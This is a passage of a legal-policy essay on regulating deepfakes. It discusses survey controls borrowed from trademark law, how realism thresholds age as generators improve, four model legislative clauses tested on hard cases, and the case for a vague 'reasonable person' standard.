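The right control for synthetic media depends on the question. To find out whether people can tell a fake from authentic clips, researchers show them both. To find out whether the fake misleads people about an event, they would show it to one randomly assigned group and the same post without it to another, then ask both groups what happened. If 40% of the first group and 12% of the second believed that a mayor took a bribe, the fake would account for the 28-point difference. This method has a weakness in politics, because a fake that confirms what most people already believe would show almost no effect.

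Lawyers have several complaints about such surveys. Written Description (2019), a blog on intellectual property law, reports a talk arguing that 15% has become a "magic number" in practice, although the law officially has none. Many of the decisions behind that number came before surveys routinely used controls, so the early 15% included people who were confused for other reasons. A result of 7% in a well-controlled survey today might be just as strong as evidence. At the same event, the law professor Barton Beebe asked about the other 85%, who understood the sign correctly and may have found it useful. For deepfakes, the equivalent group is the people who enjoy a parody that a minority takes seriously.

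In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Trademark Surveys* (2023), Beebe, Germano and colleagues criticize surveys for recording guesses as beliefs. They consider it implausible that only 9% of respondents chose "Don't know" in a survey from a dispute over whether "Pretzel Crisps" was a brand name. They recommend asking respondents how certain they are. The crisis-video experiment probably had the same problem, since students rarely answered "uncertain".

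English courts go further and reject questions that lead people to speculate about something they would not otherwise have considered. "Is this video real?" is such a question. A better survey would first ask people what the video shows and how they know, and mention fakes only afterwards.

Judges can also disregard a survey. The drinks company Pernod sued Bacardi over a Puerto Rican rum called Havana Club and presented a survey in which 18% of consumers thought that the rum or its ingredients came from Cuba. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* notes that the court ruled for Bacardi because the label also said "Puerto Rican Rum". A court that reasoned the same way about deepfakes would excuse any fake with an accurate caption, even if 18% of viewers missed the caption.

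Without a survey, a judge may rely on their own impression. According to Written Description, the judge in a case about "Miss Seventeen" girdles apparently walked around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether they would connect the product with *Seventeen* magazine.

### How thresholds age

Definitions that describe the technology become outdated fastest. Delaware's law on intimate fakes names generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and then adds "or other digital technology". Mohlin warns that courts often interpret such a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so the law might not cover simple photo editing or some future method. Iowa and Virginia require the offender to have used the victim's image. That would exclude fakes from a generator that could draw a recognizable woman from a written description, which Mohlin expects to become possible.

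The results of realism tests change with technology, even though the tests don't mention it. The table uses invented figures to show two ways this could happen.

| | Today | Better generators | A suspicious public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes that viewers flag | 55% | 22% | 72% |
| Real items that viewers flag | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Do most viewers take the fake for real? | No (45%) | Yes (78%) | No (28%) |
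| Is the gap under 10 points? | No | Yes | Yes |

As generators improve, nearly all realistic output meets both the belief test (people think it is real) and the gap test (people judge it real about as often as authentic media). The threshold then no longer separates dangerous fakes from harmless ones, and the rule works like an origin-based rule but costs more to enforce. If the public becomes suspicious of all media, the belief test covers nothing and the gap test covers everything, because people reject real and fake media alike.

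The first change has already happened for portraits and some video. The second is much further off, since unwarned viewers rarely doubted authentic items in the political-speech experiments.

Reviewing the rule at fixed intervals would help, especially if the law also named the measurements that should prompt an early review. A regulator could run the same test every year and reopen the rule if the share of authentic items that viewers flagged as fake rose by 10 percentage points, or if nearly every popular generator passed. For some harms, a drafter can keep the rule from going out of date by describing what the media shows instead of how people react. For example, the rule could cover images that look like a photograph of a particular woman, a criterion that does not change as software improves.

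### Four model clauses

A disclosure duty could read:

> Anyone who publishes an image, video or sound recording in the course of business must label it if software generated or materially altered it, if it resembles a genuine recording of something that could have happened, and if a substantial share of any group the publisher should expect to reach would take it for a genuine recording without the label. An alteration is material if it changes what people would conclude about a person, product, place or event. The label must stay noticeable for as long as the content plays or appears.

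"Software" is broader than "AI", so the clause covers the slowed-down Pelosi video if a business publishes it. A regulator would define "substantial" in guidance and revise the definition every two years. The 15% figure from trademark law is a reasonable starting point if researchers subtract a control group's answers, though the DF26 results suggest it would cover most photorealistic video.

An intimate-image offence needs no finding about belief:

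> It is an offence to share an image or video that looks like a photograph or recording and shows an identifiable person with a fabricated nude body, or in a sexual act that did not take place, knowing that the person does not consent or not caring whether they do. The offence applies even if no one would believe the image, or if a label, caption or setting reveals that it is fake. A person is identifiable if people who know them would recognize them from the image or from information shared with it.

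This combines the output-based definition that Mohlin recommends with Florida's rule against disclaimer defences. American legislators would probably have to add an exception for matters of public concern.

A fraud or election rule can depend on what the sender is trying to do:

> It is an offence to use fabricated or altered media to make someone believe that a person said or did something, or that an event took place, in order to obtain money or property dishonestly or to keep someone from voting. It is no defence that the media was unconvincing or that nobody believed it.

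Mohlin would keep a test of realism for election laws. Deception belongs in such a law, but the law can require that the sender intended to deceive, so a jury doesn't have to predict what strangers would perceive. The clause covers only attempts to stop people from voting, because a broader ban on false political media would probably face the same First Amendment objections as California's law. The clause would therefore miss most political disinformation.

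A laboratory could adopt the fourth clause voluntarily, or a regulator could impose it:

> Before releasing a generator, the developer must have an outside evaluator select its most convincing outputs, mix them with matching authentic items, and test whether untrained adults can tell them apart, reporting results for people over 65 separately. The developer must treat the generator as indistinguishable unless, in every group, the 90% interval for the gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate is entirely above 10 percentage points. If the generator is indistinguishable, the developer must put a durable mark on its output and block requests to imitate real people without their consent.

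The outside evaluator matters because a developer that wanted to avoid the duties could submit its worst clips. The clause needs no minimum number of participants, because a small study gives a wide interval, which makes it harder for the developer to show a gap above 10 points. At least on the students' results, LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2 would count as indistinguishable under this clause, and Veo 3.1 would not. The clause does little about open-source models, since users can remove the safeguards after release.

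### The clauses on hard cases

| Case | Disclosure duty | Intimate-image offence | Fraud or election rule | Laboratory evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake with a label | Covered, and the label satisfies the duty | Covered | Not covered if the sender meant people to see the label | The evaluator removes visible labels before testing |
| Crude fake aimed at older people | Covered if enough of them would believe it | Covered if it looks like a photograph | Covered | The over-65 results decide |
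| Photorealistic dragon | Not covered | Covered if it also shows an identifiable woman nude | Not covered unless the sender meant someone to believe it | No authentic dragons to compare it with |
| Lightly edited photograph | Depends on what the edit changes | Covered if the edit removes clothing | Covered if the edit carries the lie | The test should exclude edits that leave the meaning unchanged |

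The crude fake shows why the choice of observer matters. A clumsy video of a television doctor selling a miracle cure might fool 5% of all adults but 30% of those over 75. A company that used it in an advertisement on a daytime channel would have to label it under the disclosure clause, but not under a rule based on the average viewer. If the company took money for a cure it knew was useless, the fraud clause would apply however bad the video was.

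The European Commission exempts depictions of dragons from labelling only if they have no potential to mislead. The model disclosure clause drops that condition, so a video of a dragon on a toddlers' channel needs no label. This gives publishers a clear rule but protects small children less. A photorealistic picture of a Komodo dragon in a city park does need a label if enough viewers would believe it, because Komodo dragons exist and one could escape from a zoo. The intimate-image offence applies even if the background is fantastical, which closes the gap that the implausible Taylor Swift images exposed.

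Lightly edited photographs are the hardest case for every clause because a small edit can change the meaning, as in Meding and Sorge's example of an added pistol. Changing one digit in a photographed bank receipt could support a fraud, while brightening a whole sky misleads nobody. The disclosure clause gives the right result in both cases, but it requires the publisher to judge what people would conclude. Publishers will sometimes get this wrong, so a regulator should publish examples, as the Commission has done.

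### The case for a vague standard

A legislator could reasonably reject all this arithmetic and write "a reasonable person would believe it".

The Mylanta case is good evidence against a numerical threshold. One survey supported figures of 25%, 15% and under 5%, depending on which answers the court counted. If a statute had required 20%, the parties would have argued about which questions belonged in the calculation instead of whether the product misled people. Surveys also cost money, so a numerical rule would favour companies over individuals. And a precise threshold would help forgers, who could test a clip on volunteers and add flaws until it scored just below the line.

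Vague words also let courts respond to facts that no drafter foresaw. A figure of 10% might be trivial for a holiday advertisement and alarming for a false evacuation order. The judges in the Beefeater case kept this freedom by refusing to fix a percentage.

People soon attach numbers to a vague standard. Trademark law has no official threshold, but lawyers ended up with 15%, taken partly from surveys without controls. No legislature chose that figure or has a duty to review it. A vague standard also gives little guidance to a moderator with thousands of reports to decide, or to a company choosing whether to release a generator next week.

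The form of the threshold should depend on the consequence of crossing it. Criminal offences should use words that a jury can apply to one defendant, and should depend where possible on what the image shows or what the sender intended. A number is most useful in a laboratory protocol, where one body can repeat the same test on every generator. For disclosure duties, a regulator could offer a number as a safe harbour. A publisher would be safe from a fine if its properly controlled survey found that fewer than, say, 5% of each expected audience group were misled. Publishers who skipped the survey would still face the ordinary, vaguer test.
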